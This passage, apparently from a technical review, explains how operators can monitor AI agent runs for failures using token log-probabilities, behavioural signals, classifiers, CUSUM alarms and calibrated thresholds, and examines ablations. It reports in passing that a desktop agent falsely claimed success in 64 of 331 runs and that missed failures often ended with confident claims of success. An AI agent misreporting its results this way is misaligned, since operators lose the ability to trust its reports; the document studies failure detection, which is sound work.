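There is some evidence of this in mathematical reasoning. *TokUR* (2025) tested ways of detecting wrong solutions on three sets of maths problems. Dividing the total log-likelihood by the number of tokens consistently lowered its AUROC, and length alone was a competitive predictor. The unnormalised score had apparently benefited from wrong solutions being longer. The tests used single solutions rather than agent runs, but the same could easily apply to agents. Normalising may not be enough to fix the problem, since *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) counts length-normalised scores among the existing methods that only partly correct for length bias.

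An operator can correct the minimum for step length using successful runs as a baseline. Let $F(m)$ be the share of tokens in those runs with a log-probability of $m$ or lower. The chance that a healthy step of $n$ tokens has a minimum this low is then about $1-(1-F(m))^n$, and the operator can set the threshold on this chance instead of on the minimum. If one healthy token in 2,000 is at least as unlikely as the wrong argument value, a minimum that low would be suspicious in a 40-token step, where the chance is 2%, but fairly ordinary in a 400-token step, where it is 18%.

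It is also worth computing the AUROC of the token count alone. If the log-probability score does no better, it probably adds nothing.

### Combining the steps of a run

Suppose a run has three steps of 60, 40 and 100 tokens. The second step is the faulty 40-token call, and all other tokens have a probability of 0.99.

| Run score | No mistake | Mistake in step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the last step | −0.010 | −0.010 |
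| Mean over all tokens | −0.010 | −0.015 |
| Mean of the three step means | −0.010 | −0.019 |
| Lowest step mean | −0.010 | −0.036 |
| Lowest token | −0.010 | −1.05 |
| Last step mean minus first | 0 | 0 |
| Largest drop between adjacent steps | 0 | −0.026 |

The last step's mean is useless here because the mistake came in an earlier step. The mean over all tokens includes the mistake but gives long steps more weight, so a long closing message can outweigh a short, faulty tool call. Averaging the step means gives each step the same weight.

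Zhang and colleagues use the last-step mean and the all-token mean as baselines, and argue that the last step alone can overestimate a run's chance of success. If a run succeeds only when every step is right, and the steps are independent, its chance of success is the product of the steps' chances of being right. Ten steps that are each 95% likely to be right give about a 60% chance of success, while the last step alone would give 95%. A monitor can't get this figure by multiplying token probabilities, because they measure how likely the wording is rather than whether the step is right.

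Scoring a whole run by its lowest token log-probability brings back the length effect. Ten healthy steps of 40 tokens each contain 400 tokens, so if each token has a 1% chance of falling below the cut-off, 98% of such runs would score below it.

Changes between steps can show a dip that an average hides. If $m_t$ is the mean of step $t$, the change is

$$\Delta_t = m_{t+1} - m_t$$

In the example, the changes of −0.026 and +0.026 cancel out, so the difference between the last step and the first is zero and only the largest drop shows the mistake. Comparing steps can also cause false alarms when an agent moves from a fixed-format tool call to free text, where lower log-probabilities are normal. Comparing tool calls with tool calls and messages with messages is safer.

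A monitor meant to stop a run early can use only the steps so far. It can update a mean or minimum after each step, but it can't determine whether the current step will be the last.

### Three feature sets

An operator can compute several statistics instead of choosing one, and train a classifier on them using runs with known outcomes. AgentStop and Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC, Zhang and colleagues' method) do this for agents, and HALT does it for single answers.

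| | AgentStop | HTC | HALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it scores | a run so far, after a fixed step | a finished run | one answer |
| Log-probabilities used | ten smallest of each step | summaries of each step, including top alternatives | top 20 at every token |
| Features | ten per step, plus length and repetition | 48 per run | 25 per token |
| Classifier | decision trees | logistic regression | recurrent neural network |

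For each step, AgentStop takes the ten smallest token log-probabilities and converts them back to probabilities. It also uses the number of tokens in the step and the step's overlap with the previous one, which is the length of the longest sequence the two have in common divided by the length of the previous step. Pham and colleagues train a separate classifier for each step number, using features from all steps up to that point. The classifier for step 5 therefore uses 50 probabilities, five token counts and four overlaps.

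The choice of ten values per step seems to matter little. In Pham and colleagues' example, using anywhere from one to 20 values changed the AUROC by at most 0.05. But ten values cover 2% of a question-answering step at its limit of 512 tokens, and only 0.24% of a coding step at its limit of 4,096. The classifier can use the token count to account for this difference.

HTC reduces a run of any length to 48 numerical features. Nineteen describe change, mostly between steps, such as the average change in confidence and the largest drop. Fourteen describe the first and last steps, ten describe the average level and variation of several step statistics, and five are counts of steps and tokens. A logistic regression gives each feature a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability of success. One version sets the weights of less useful features to zero. It kept an average of 5 to 23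 features, depending on the dataset.

There are fewer than 48 distinct measurements. Four pairs of features have identical definitions, for example `first_attention_spread` and `first_confidence_volatility`. The average change between steps is also the total change divided by the number of transitions, because the intermediate values cancel out.

HTC's "attention entropy" is a bigger problem for anyone interpreting the results. Despite its name, it uses neither the model's attention mechanism nor the alternatives at a position. HTC divides each token's confidence $r_i$ by the total for the step, and computes the entropy of the resulting shares:

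$$\pi_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j} \qquad\qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i \ln \pi_i$$

When all tokens have the same confidence, this equals $\ln n$, which is 3.69 for 40 tokens and 5.99 for 400. If the confidences are token probabilities, the mistake in the 40-token call lowers it by only 0.007, while making the step ten times longer raises it by 2.30. It therefore mostly measures step length. Yet its average over the run ranked among the five most important features more often than any other feature. The five step and token counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.78 on seven pooled datasets, compared with 0.84 for all 48 features.

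HALT keeps the order of the tokens instead of summarising them. At each token it uses the 20 log-probabilities and five numbers computed from them, which are their average, the rank of the chosen token, the entropy over all 20, the entropy over the alternatives without the chosen token, and the change in "decision entropy" since the previous token. Decision entropy depends only on the probability $p$ of the chosen token:

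$$H_b(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

In the faulty tool call, it rises from 0.06 to 0.65 at the wrong argument value and falls back at the next token. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one position at a time and keeps a memory of the positions it has already processed, reads these features forwards and backwards. HALT then averages the 15% of positions where the network responds most strongly. On validation data, this scored 1.8 points better than averaging all positions and 2.4 points better than taking the maximum, which suggests that a compromise between the mean and the maximum can work well.

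Shapiro and colleagues tested the features by adding them one at a time. They scored the detector with macro-F1, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of cases it finds, averaged over correct and hallucinated answers. A perfect score is 1.

| Features | Macro-F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 log-probabilities only | 0.616 | – |
| + their average | 0.618 | +0.002 |
| + entropy of the alternatives | 0.647 | +0.029 |
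| + rank of the chosen token | 0.657 | +0.010 |
| + entropy over all 20 | 0.660 | +0.003 |
| + change in decision entropy (full HALT) | 0.670 | +0.010 |
| Five computed features, without the 20 log-probabilities | 0.638 | −0.032 from full HALT |

The entropy of the alternatives helped most, although the gains depend on the order in which the researchers added the features. The entropy over all 20 overlaps with it and might have helped more if added first. An API that returns fewer alternatives would still be useful, because HALT scored 0.593 with one log-probability per token and 0.635 with five. Length doesn't explain most of HALT's performance, since length alone had an AUROC of 0.56 and HALT had 0.72.

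The best classifier that used only summary statistics scored 0.430, which Shapiro and colleagues take as evidence that summaries discard useful information. The gap probably overstates the loss. Weighted random guessing scored 0.507 on the same test, so the classifier may have scored low partly because of where it drew the line between correct and hallucinated answers. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents, macro-F1 was 0.372 for the average entropy of the alternatives and 0.657 for HALT, but their AUROCs were much closer, at 0.663 and 0.707. The single-number baselines did not include the minimum log-probability or the $k$ smallest, which are better suited to finding one bad token.

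These tests covered single answers, not agents that call tools or recover from errors. The answers came from various sources, and the researchers ran each one through Llama 3.1 8B to measure the probability that model assigned to it. When Llama wrote the answers, HALT's AUROC ranged from 0.59 on summaries to 0.90 on one set of reading-comprehension questions. The network also reads each answer backwards from its end, so a monitor could use it to check a finished tool call before the call runs, but not to interrupt the model while it is writing. A version that reads only forwards scored 0.600.

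HALT needs far more labelled data than most operators have. Shapiro and colleagues trained it on about 60,000 answers, while Zhang and colleagues had at most 500 runs per dataset. When they tried neural networks that read the raw log-probability sequences of 100 to 400 runs, the networks had higher errors than HTC's logistic regression, and their results varied much more. An operator with a few hundred labelled runs should therefore start with a few statistics per step and a simple classifier.

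## Combining log-probabilities with behavioural signals in a running alarm

A monitor that raises alarms during a run has to combine each step's log-probability scores with the rest of the log, update the result as new steps arrive and compare it with a threshold. An operator can either train a classifier on runs labelled as successes or failures, or fit a model to successful runs only and raise an alarm when a new run departs from them. The better choice depends mostly on what runs the operator has.

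### Training on successes and failures

AgentStop, the classifier that uses each step's ten least likely tokens, has to be trained on both successful and failed runs. Pham and colleagues labelled their runs by using benchmarks that include a way to grade the result. They had 500 coding runs, of which 94 succeeded. On FRAMES, a set of questions that require several documents, they had 668 runs, of which 62% succeeded. Each classifier is specific to an agent, a type of task and a step, so a new agent needs a new set of runs. There is also less training data for later steps. Successful FRAMES runs usually take two to four steps, which leaves few successes for training a step-5 classifier.

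A simpler classifier needs fewer labels. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) tests one with a single feature, the average probability $z$ of all tokens in the run, leaving out a final step that only submits the answer. A logistic function converts it to a chance of success:

$$\hat c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

An operator only has to fit $a$ and $b$ to the labelled runs. They can also add behavioural features, such as the number of tool errors, each of which requires fitting one more weight.

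*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger model and no log-probabilities. The researchers train a recurrent network on the text of each step, including the tool call and its result. They use 70% of the runs for training and 10% each for setting the alarm threshold, choosing the best version of the network and testing it.

A label for the whole run doesn't show when the run went wrong. Huang and colleagues therefore label each step by whether the run fails within the next $H$ steps. If a run fails at step 20 and $H$ is 3, the positive labels start at step 17. With no limit on $H$, every step of a failed run gets a positive label, including early steps where the agent had made no mistake. With a larger $H$, the alarm gave earlier warnings but sometimes caught fewer failures. Pan and colleagues instead mark the first critical error that the agent never corrects, and treat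 the steps before it as sound. This is more precise, but a person or another model has to find the error in every failed run.

The training data should include several runs of each task, with both successes and failures where possible, so that the classifier doesn't learn only which tasks are hard. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues point out that predicted difficulty is still useful, for example for deciding whether to attempt a task or which model to give it to.

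### Fitting only successful runs

A new agent may not have failed often enough to train a classifier, and its next failure may look nothing like the earlier ones. A monitor that models only healthy behaviour avoids both problems. For example, *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains a network to compress an agent's plan and then rebuild it. Such a network tends to rebuild unfamiliar plans badly, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unusual plan.

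This design still needs labels, because the operator has to confirm that the runs in the healthy baseline succeeded rather than rely on the agent's claims. In Kumar and colleagues' desktop tests, 64 of the agent's 331 claims of success were false, so a baseline built from those claims would be 19% failures. The operator needs an automatic check of the outcome or a person to review a sample of runs. The baseline can be as small as 15 healthy runs, the minimum Dubey sets.

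The main weakness is that unusual behaviour isn't necessarily a mistake. The alarm may go off when an agent solves a problem in an unusual way, and it will miss an agent that fails while behaving normally.

### Predicting the next step

Dubey's monitor learns only from healthy runs to predict each step from the steps before it, and treats large prediction errors as evidence of trouble. It divides the 43 numbers recorded at each step into three channels.

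| Channel | Numbers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Text ($e$) | 32 | an encoding of the step's text |
| Uncertainty ($u$) | 4 | summaries of the token surprisals |
| Metadata ($m$) | 7 | type of action, logarithm of the delay, output length, error flag |

A crude, fixed rule encodes the text by assigning every three-character string to one of 32 slots, without a language model. This is fast, but the encoding represents spelling rather than meaning. In the refund run, writing 4471 instead of 4417 would alter only a few of the strings, so the text channel would probably barely change. A later version also includes tool results in the text, so corrupted results can affect this channel.

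The four surprisal summaries are the only part that needs log-probabilities. The paper doesn't specify them, but the mean and the largest surprisal would be natural choices.

Each channel has its own predictor, an echo-state network. At each step it updates a list of numbers, $h_t$, that acts as a memory of the run so far, and uses it to predict the next step's measurements:

$$h_t = (1-\alpha)\,h_{t-1} + \alpha \tanh\!\left(W h_{t-1} + W_{\text{in}}\,x_t\right)$$

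$$\hat x_{t+1} = A_h h_t + A_x x_t + v$$

Here $x_t$ is the channel's measurements at step $t$, and $\hat x_{t+1}$ is the prediction for the next step. The fixed random matrices $W$ and $W_{\text{in}}$ combine the run's past measurements into many different mixtures. The function tanh keeps values between −1 and 1, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly new steps replace old ones in the memory. The monitor learns only $A_h$, $A_x$ and $v$, which set how much the mixtures, the current measurements and a constant contribute to the prediction. Ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large weights, finds them in a single calculation.

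Fitting the monitor takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a recurrent network that learns all its weights. The speed is useful because the operator has to refit the monitor for each new deployment.

The monitor then compares the prediction with what happened:

$$r_{k,d} = \frac{x_{t,d}-\hat x_{t,d,k}}{\sigma_d} \qquad\qquad q_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\max_d\, r_{k,d}^2$$

Here $r_{k,d}$ is network $k$'s error on measurement $d$, divided by $\sigma_d$, the typical prediction error for that measurement on healthy runs held out from fitting. The monitor takes the largest squared error in the channel. Dubey averages over $K$ networks with different random matrices, so the result depends less on any one of them. Suppose the networks predict an average surprisal of 0.30, the actual value is 0.54 and the typical error is 0.08. The scaled error is then $(0.54 - 0.30)/0.08 = 3$, and its square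 is 9.

Squaring the deviation makes surprisal that is lower than expected count as much as surprisal that is higher. This could help detect an agent stuck in a loop, whose repeated calls may have unusually high probabilities. Those steps would look safe under a score that counts only low confidence as risky.

### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

One surprising step may mean nothing, while several mildly surprising steps in a row may mean that the agent has gone off course. CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), a method from the 1950s, keeps a running total for each channel:

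$$S_t^{(c)} = \max\!\left(0,\; S_{t-1}^{(c)} + z(q_t^{(c)}) - \kappa\right), \qquad S_0^{(c)} = 0$$

The function $z$ rescales $q_t^{(c)}$, the error in channel $c$, relative to healthy runs. The monitor subtracts an allowance $\kappa$ at every step so that ordinary variation doesn't accumulate. The following example uses an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm threshold of 2.5.

| Step | Score | Score minus allowance | Running total |
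|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

The alarm goes off at step 5, although no single score comes near the threshold of 2.5. Without the floor at zero, the −0.3 from the first step would carry over, and the total at step 5 would be only 2.4. In a long run, negative scores from early steps could then add up and hide a later failure.

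CUSUM is less suitable for catching a single serious mistake. If the refund call scored 2.9, the total would rise to 2.4, just short of an alarm, and the agent would refund the customer for the wrong kettle. The closing message's ordinary score would then lower the total. To catch a mistake like this, an operator should check the surprisal of each risky call on its own before the harness executes it.

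Dubey compared the echo-state monitor with a Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far each step is from the healthy average and doesn't accumulate evidence across steps. The monitor's advantage depended on how long the run continued after the failure began. On 1,002 runs with planted failures, its detection rate was 40 percentage points higher than the detector's when at least nine steps remained, but only nine points higher when three or fewer remained. On two collections of short runs, the Mahalanobis detector had the higher AUROC.

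### Keeping the channels apart

The monitor could put all 43 measurements into one score, but four surprisal summaries would then have little influence. Suppose each of the four shifts by three standard deviations and the other 39 stay at their averages. The average shift over all measurements is

$$\frac{4 \times 3 + 39 \times 0}{43} = 0.28$$

Averaging more measurements also reduces random variation, so 0.28 exaggerates the loss somewhat. If the measurements vary independently, the shift is six times the random variation in the four-number average but only 1.8 times the random variation in the 43-number average, where it is much easier to mistake for noise.

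The equation for $q_t$ takes the largest error instead of the average, which causes a milder version of the same problem. With independent, normally distributed errors, the largest of four squared errors in a healthy step is typically about 2, and the largest of 43 is about 5.8, so a squared error of 9 stands out much more among four errors than among 43.

Dubey therefore runs CUSUM separately on each channel and uses the highest total as the monitor's score:

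$$s_t = \max_{c\,\in\,\{e,u,m\}} S_t^{(c)}$$

This step mattered more than the choice of predictor. When he gave a conventional recurrent network the same separate channels, it did better than the echo-state network. An operator who already has a way of scoring each channel could probably keep it and get most of the benefit by adding CUSUM and the maximum.

Each separate channel is another source of false alarms. If each of three channels would exceed the threshold in 4% of healthy runs, at least one of them could do so in up to 12%. The operator has to raise the threshold to compensate, which makes every channel less sensitive. A log-probability channel that adds no information could therefore make the monitor slightly worse. In Dubey's tests, removing the log-probability channel made almost no difference.

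### Setting the threshold from healthy runs

To set the threshold $\theta$, Dubey runs the fitted monitor on a separate set of healthy runs, records the highest score in each, and takes a quantile of those values:

$$\theta = Q_{1-\beta}\left(\left\{\max_t s_t : \text{healthy validation runs}\right\}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the false-alarm rate that the operator will accept. Using one value per run accounts for the extra chances a long run has to trigger an alarm. If each healthy step had an independent 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, 64% of healthy 20-step runs would trigger at least one alarm. Using one value per run also makes the statistics easier to justify. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which sets alarms for two-armed robots this way, notes that runs can be interchangeable even though the steps within them are not.

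*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), another robotics paper, explains why such a threshold limits false alarms. If a new successful run comes from the same source as the validation runs, its highest score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with theirs. With 99 validation runs, the new run has a 10% chance of ranking among the top ten of the 100, so setting the threshold at the tenth-highest validation score gives a false-alarm rate of at most 10%.

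That limit is an average over all the validation sets an operator might have collected. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that it may not hold exactly for the particular set in use. A large deviation is most likely with few runs. If an operator has 15 healthy runs and sets the threshold at the highest score, the average false-alarm rate is 1 in 16, or about 6%, but an unlucky set of 15 could give a much higher rate.

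### CURA's alarm

CURA, Kumar and colleagues' monitor for desktop agents, also accumulates evidence with CUSUM and fits only successful runs, but it uses no log-probabilities. At each step it computes six behavioural signals:

- how often the last ten steps' reasoning contained phrases such as "not working"
- how unusual the step's duration, screen change, output length and reasoning length are for that type of action
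- how far the new screenshot is from the one a simple model predicted
- the number of output tokens
- how widely the agent's visits are spread over different screens
- how new the current screen is, which counts against risk because an agent that stops reaching new screens may be stuck

It standardises each signal $s_j$ against successful runs, adds them up, and applies CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5:

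$$S_t = \sum_{j=1}^{6}\operatorname{sign}_j\,\frac{s_{j,t}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j} \qquad\qquad W_t = \max(0,\,W_{t-1}+S_t-0.5)$$

The researchers chose each signal's sign in advance so that a higher total always means more risk. They add the signals, whereas Dubey takes the largest. With six signals, dilution is a smaller problem than with 43, and several weak warnings at the same step can reinforce each other. An operator with access to log-probabilities could add a seventh term for surprisal, although Kumar and colleagues found that log-probabilities didn't help predict this agent's failures after controlling for run length.

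The method's biggest improvement over a plain quantile is how it sets the threshold. It divides the successful runs into two groups, fits the monitor on one and uses the other to test thresholds, starting with the highest. For each threshold, it counts the held-out successes that would trigger an alarm and calculates how likely so few alarms would be if the true false-alarm rate were 10%. If that probability is at most 5%, the threshold passes and the method tries the next lower one. It stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed.

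With 100 held-out successes, a threshold that flags four of them passes, because a true false-alarm rate of 10% would produce four or fewer flags only 2.4% of the time. With five flags, the corresponding probability is 5.8%, which is above the 5% cutoff, so the threshold fails. A plain quantile would allow about ten flags. The stricter method guarantees with 95% confidence that the selected threshold's false-alarm rate is at most 10%, but it needs more data. Even if no held-out run triggers an alarm, the operator needs at least 29 successes to certify a 10% limit and 59 to certify a 5% limit, in addition to the runs used for fitting.

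Stopping at the first failure keeps the researchers from accepting a bad threshold just because they tested many. Lower thresholds always produce more false alarms, so the researchers can select a bad one only if the first bad threshold they test passes by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time.

At the 10% limit, CURA detected 42.3% of failures and had an actual false-alarm rate of 6.6%. Half the detections came at least 31 steps before the end of the run. These figures come from replaying the alarm on runs that included the successes used to choose the threshold. Kumar and colleagues therefore also divided the successes into three groups, one each for fitting, choosing the threshold and testing, and repeated this 200 times.

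| False-alarm limit | Realised rate, replay | Failures detected, replay | Median steps before the end | Realised rate, unseen successes | Failures detected, three-way split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 | 1.9% | 24% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 | 5.6% | 41% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 | 14.0% | 56% |

The false-alarm rate on unseen successes exceeded the 10% limit in 4.5% of the repetitions, close to the 5% that the method allows. Much of the detection seems to come from the length of failed runs. An alarm that goes off at step 40 detected 34% of failures at the same limit, and so did CUSUM on the token count alone. CURA did modestly better than both at this limit, but had no clear advantage over the token count at a 5% limit.

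### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so even a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. CURA's detection rate varied widely by type of task. It caught 17 of 28 failures in tasks involving several applications, two of nine in the browser, and none of the five in the document editor and media player. The failures it missed were mostly runs that ended quickly, without repetition, and with a confident claim of success.

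The limit also applies to all successful runs taken together, so the false-alarm rate on a particular type of task can exceed it. The rate was 6.6% overall but 10.8% on successful multi-application runs. With only 65 such runs, the difference could be chance, but an operator whose users mostly request this type of task should calibrate on it separately. The guarantee does not cover successful runs under new conditions either. When Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger planning model, the false-alarm rate tripled.

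In the replay, 19 of CURA's 49 alarms were false. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. When the researchers simulated stopping every flagged run, using a threshold that flagged 10% of successes, they saved 28.3% of output tokens, but the share of tasks solved fell from 80.3% to 72.3%. Asking a stronger model to inspect the run and correct the agent does less harm. With the 20% limit, they tried this on 70 tasks the agent had previously failed. The alarm went off in 38 of the new runs, and the agent solved 23 of the 70 tasks, although it might have solved some of them on a second attempt anyway.

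Some failures do not show in an agent's behaviour, so a behavioural alarm cannot detect them. In one document-editing task, the agent correctly carried out a plan based on wrong assumptions about style. That run would have scored 0.29 out of 1, while the same agent scored 0.99 when it received the right content, yet its behaviour looked normal in both runs.

A direct check may work better for mistakes like these when the operator can define a correct result. Dubey wrote checks that recalculate an agent's stated total from the tool results it received. On the same set of runs, these checks caught 60% of failures and flagged none of the 63 successes, while his statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 successes. For the refund agent, an equivalent check would look up order 4471 and compare its date with the month the customer gave.

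## What happens when log-probabilities are removed from a behavioural monitor

The most direct way to test whether a monitor needs log-probabilities is to remove them and measure how much worse it performs, which is called an ablation. Dubey did this with his own monitor and found almost no change in performance. This is encouraging for operators whose provider withholds log-probabilities, but the result applies narrowly, partly because of how his monitor combines its channels. Kumar and colleagues also got discouraging results for log-probabilities, but they compared them with behavioural signals rather than removing them from a monitor.

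### Value alone and value added

A signal can predict failure well and still add nothing if the monitor's other signals already contain the same information. Kumar and colleagues provide a good example that doesn't involve log-probabilities. They built a score for finished desktop runs by adding one group of signals at a time.

| Signals added, in order | AUROC of the group's best signal alone | AUROC of the score so far | Gain |
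|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps and output tokens | 0.802 | 0.794 | – |
| Phrases such as "going in circles", and related signs | 0.760 | 0.797 | +0.003 |
| Unusual duration, output length or screen change | 0.788 | 0.803 | +0.006 |
| Unusual next screen | 0.741 | 0.828 | +0.025 |

The unusual-screen signal was weaker on its own than the best signal in any other group, yet it added the most to the combined monitor. The gains depend on the order in which signals are added, because a signal added last has to improve on all the others. Even so, nobody could have predicted the gains from the standalone scores in the middle column. A log-probability score's standalone performance likewise doesn't show how much it would add to a monitor. To find out, an operator has to build one monitor with only behavioural signals and another that also uses log-probabilities, and test both on the same runs.

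The result may also differ between agents. When the score was refitted for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a weaker open-weight agent, including the unusual-screen signal gave an AUROC of 0.768, lower than the 0.784 from length alone.

### Refitting and matching false alarms

After removing log-probabilities, the operator has to refit the monitor. Suppose a monitor adds a surprisal score to a repetition score and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 3. A failing run that scores 2 on each totals 4, so the monitor catches it. Without surprisal, the total drops to 2 and the monitor misses it. But if the two signals always rise together, refitting would double the weight on repetition and the monitor would catch the run again. An operator who skipped the refit would wrongly conclude that the monitor needs log-probabilities.

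When log-probabilities are removed from a monitor, its alarm threshold needs to be reset. If the monitor takes the highest score from several channels, removing one can only lower its scores, on healthy runs as well as failed ones. Keeping the old threshold would reduce both detections and false alarms, and a comparison of the two versions would not separate these effects. The thresholds should give both versions the same false-alarm rate on successful runs that were not used to fit either one.

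AUROC alone isn't enough for this comparison, because it covers every threshold, including ones nobody would use, and researchers often compute it on finished runs. CURA's AUROC was only 0.026 higher than that of a plain token count, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But when both were used as live alarms with a 20% limit on false alarms, CURA detected 56% of failures and the token count detected 38%. Their actual false-alarm rates were similar, at 14.0% and 15.9%.

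Sometimes a monitor improves when it loses a signal. Kumar and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.828 with their best eight signals and 0.811 with all fourteen. The signals overlapped heavily, and there were only 71 failures for setting fourteen weights. Adding a dozen log-probability statistics to a monitor trained on a small dataset could also lower its AUROC, even if the statistics were informative. One way to check is to train a third monitor with the log-probabilities shuffled between runs. It has as many inputs as the monitor with unshuffled log-probabilities, so any difference in performance between the two comes from the information in the log-probabilities.

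### Run length and task difficulty

Since length alone can predict failure, the behavioural version of the monitor should include the step number and token count. Otherwise, log-probabilities may seem useful only because they vary with length.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, measured how large this effect can be. He had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and state at every step how confident it was that it would succeed. Over all steps, the stated confidence predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.740. The step number alone reached 0.817, because successful runs tended to end sooner, so most late steps came from failed runs. Over the first three steps, the step number scored 0.499, no better than guessing, and the stated confidence scored 0.689.

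Comparing runs at the same step removes this advantage. It also matches how a live alarm works, since the length of the current run is not yet known.

Task difficulty can also inflate a monitor's AUROC, so it needs a separate control. Hathidara gave every step its task's average confidence, so that the score could only separate tasks. The AUROC for the first three steps was then 0.825. When he compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, it was 0.606. These figures are for stated confidence, but a log-probability score could depend on difficulty in the same way.

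Controlling for difficulty takes a lot of data. Only 20 of the 128 tasks had both a successful and a failed attempt, so the 95% interval for the 0.606 is wide, from 0.515 to 0.696. Kumar and colleagues recorded one run per task for each agent, so they couldn't compare an agent's successful and failed attempts at the same task, and some of their signals may detect hard tasks more than failing runs.

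### How small a gain a test can detect

An AUROC measured on a few hundred runs is imprecise. With $n_f$ failures, $n_s$ successes and an AUROC of $A$, a common approximation of its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_f-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_s-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_f\, n_s}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A} \qquad\qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

Here $Q_1$ approximates the chance that two random failures both rank above one random success, and $Q_2$ the chance that one random failure ranks above two random successes. For CURA's 71 failures and 290 successes and an AUROC of 0.80, $Q_1$ is 0.667 and $Q_2$ is 0.711, so

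$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 + 70 \times 0.0267 + 289 \times 0.0711}{71 \times 290}} \approx 0.033$$

The 95% interval for the AUROC runs from 0.735 to 0.865. A gain of 0.02 from adding log-probabilities would be small compared with the uncertainty in the AUROC with or without them.

Testing both monitors on the same runs gives a more precise estimate of the difference between their AUROCs, because an unusually easy set of runs raises both scores and much of the chance variation cancels. If each AUROC estimate has standard error $\text{SE}$ and the correlation between them is $r$, the standard error of their difference is $\text{SE}\sqrt{2(1-r)}$.

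| Correlation between the two AUROCs | Standard error of the difference | Smallest observed gain whose 95% interval excludes zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (different runs for each monitor) | 0.047 | 0.092 |
| 0.8 | 0.021 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 | 0.015 | 0.029 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

The operator doesn't need to know $r$ to calculate the interval. Kumar and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of their tasks with replacement, computed the difference between the two AUROCs in each sample, and used the spread of those differences to get the interval. The sampling should be by task rather than by step, because the steps of a run share one outcome and aren't independent evidence.

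Two of their results illustrate the role of $r$. The unusual-screen signal added 0.025, with a one-sided *p*-value of 0.043. The full score's lead over the token count was slightly larger, at 0.026, but its *p*-value was 0.101. This is probably because the score ranks most runs the same way with or without one signal, while the full score's ranking differs more from the token count's.

A study would need about 17 times as many runs as CURA's, or roughly 1,200 failures and 5,000 successes, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.01 with a correlation of 0.9. Few agent studies are that large. An operator should therefore decide before running an ablation how large a gain would justify collecting log-probabilities. If that gain is 0.03 and the interval runs from −0.02 to +0.05, the difference isn't statistically significant, but the test hasn't ruled out a worthwhile gain.

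Detection rates are also imprecise. With 71 failures, each one accounts for 1.4 percentage points. Suppose that, without log-probabilities, the monitor misses four failures it had caught and catches one it had missed. The detection rate drops by 4.2 points, but if each of those five changes were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen 38% of the time.

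### Dubey's ablation

Dubey removed the surprisal channel from his three-channel monitor in the four collections of runs that included it. AUROC changed by 0.000 and the detection rate by 0.002, or one failure in 500. He concludes that a monitor needs structured tool results rather than log-probabilities, and that it loses almost nothing if a provider withholds log-probabilities.

The study's methods could reveal a useful group of signals. A separate test added nine measurements of the content of tool results, such as how little a result resembles the query and whether its data format is valid. Detection of corrupted content rose from 27% to 58% across 313 runs, and the monitor caught 96 failures it had previously missed without losing any it had caught before. The surprisal channel did not produce a similar improvement.

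The paper reports the surprisal result in much less detail. It doesn't name the four collections or their models, and it gives no sample sizes, interval, or count of failures gained and lost. It refers readers to a file called `telemetry_dependence.csv` in the project's public repository, `agent-trajectory-sentinel`, for these details, and the file is worth checking before relying on the result. The change of 0.000 is apparently an average over the four collections, so it could conceal a gain of 0.03 in two of them and a loss of 0.03 in the other two.

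The paper describes only one collection in enough detail to estimate the likely precision. It has 125 runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 65 of them failures, and an AUROC of 0.794, which implies a standard error of about 0.040. If all four collections were this size and the correlation were 0.9, the interval for the average difference would be about ±0.017. That would rule out a large benefit from log-probabilities, but not a gain of 0.01.

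The paper also doesn't state whether the Gemini runs included log-probabilities. They could have, since at least one developer has reported getting them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey gave Gemini and a Qwen2.5 model the same task, tools and plan for planting failures. Among failures with a similar number of steps left after the failure began, the monitor detected 53% for Gemini and 56% for Qwen. This would be independent evidence that a monitor can do without log-probabilities, but only if the Gemini runs had none.

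### How a maximum can hide a useful channel

The monitor's design alone could produce a result close to zero. This is an analysis of the design, not a finding of the paper. The monitor uses only its highest channel at each step, so removing a channel that is seldom the highest changes few scores, even if that channel predicts failure well. Here are six invented runs, with the highest total each channel reached.

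| Run | Outcome | Text | Surprisal | Metadata | Highest of all three | Highest without surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | failed | 40 | 6 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| B | failed | 30 | 5 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
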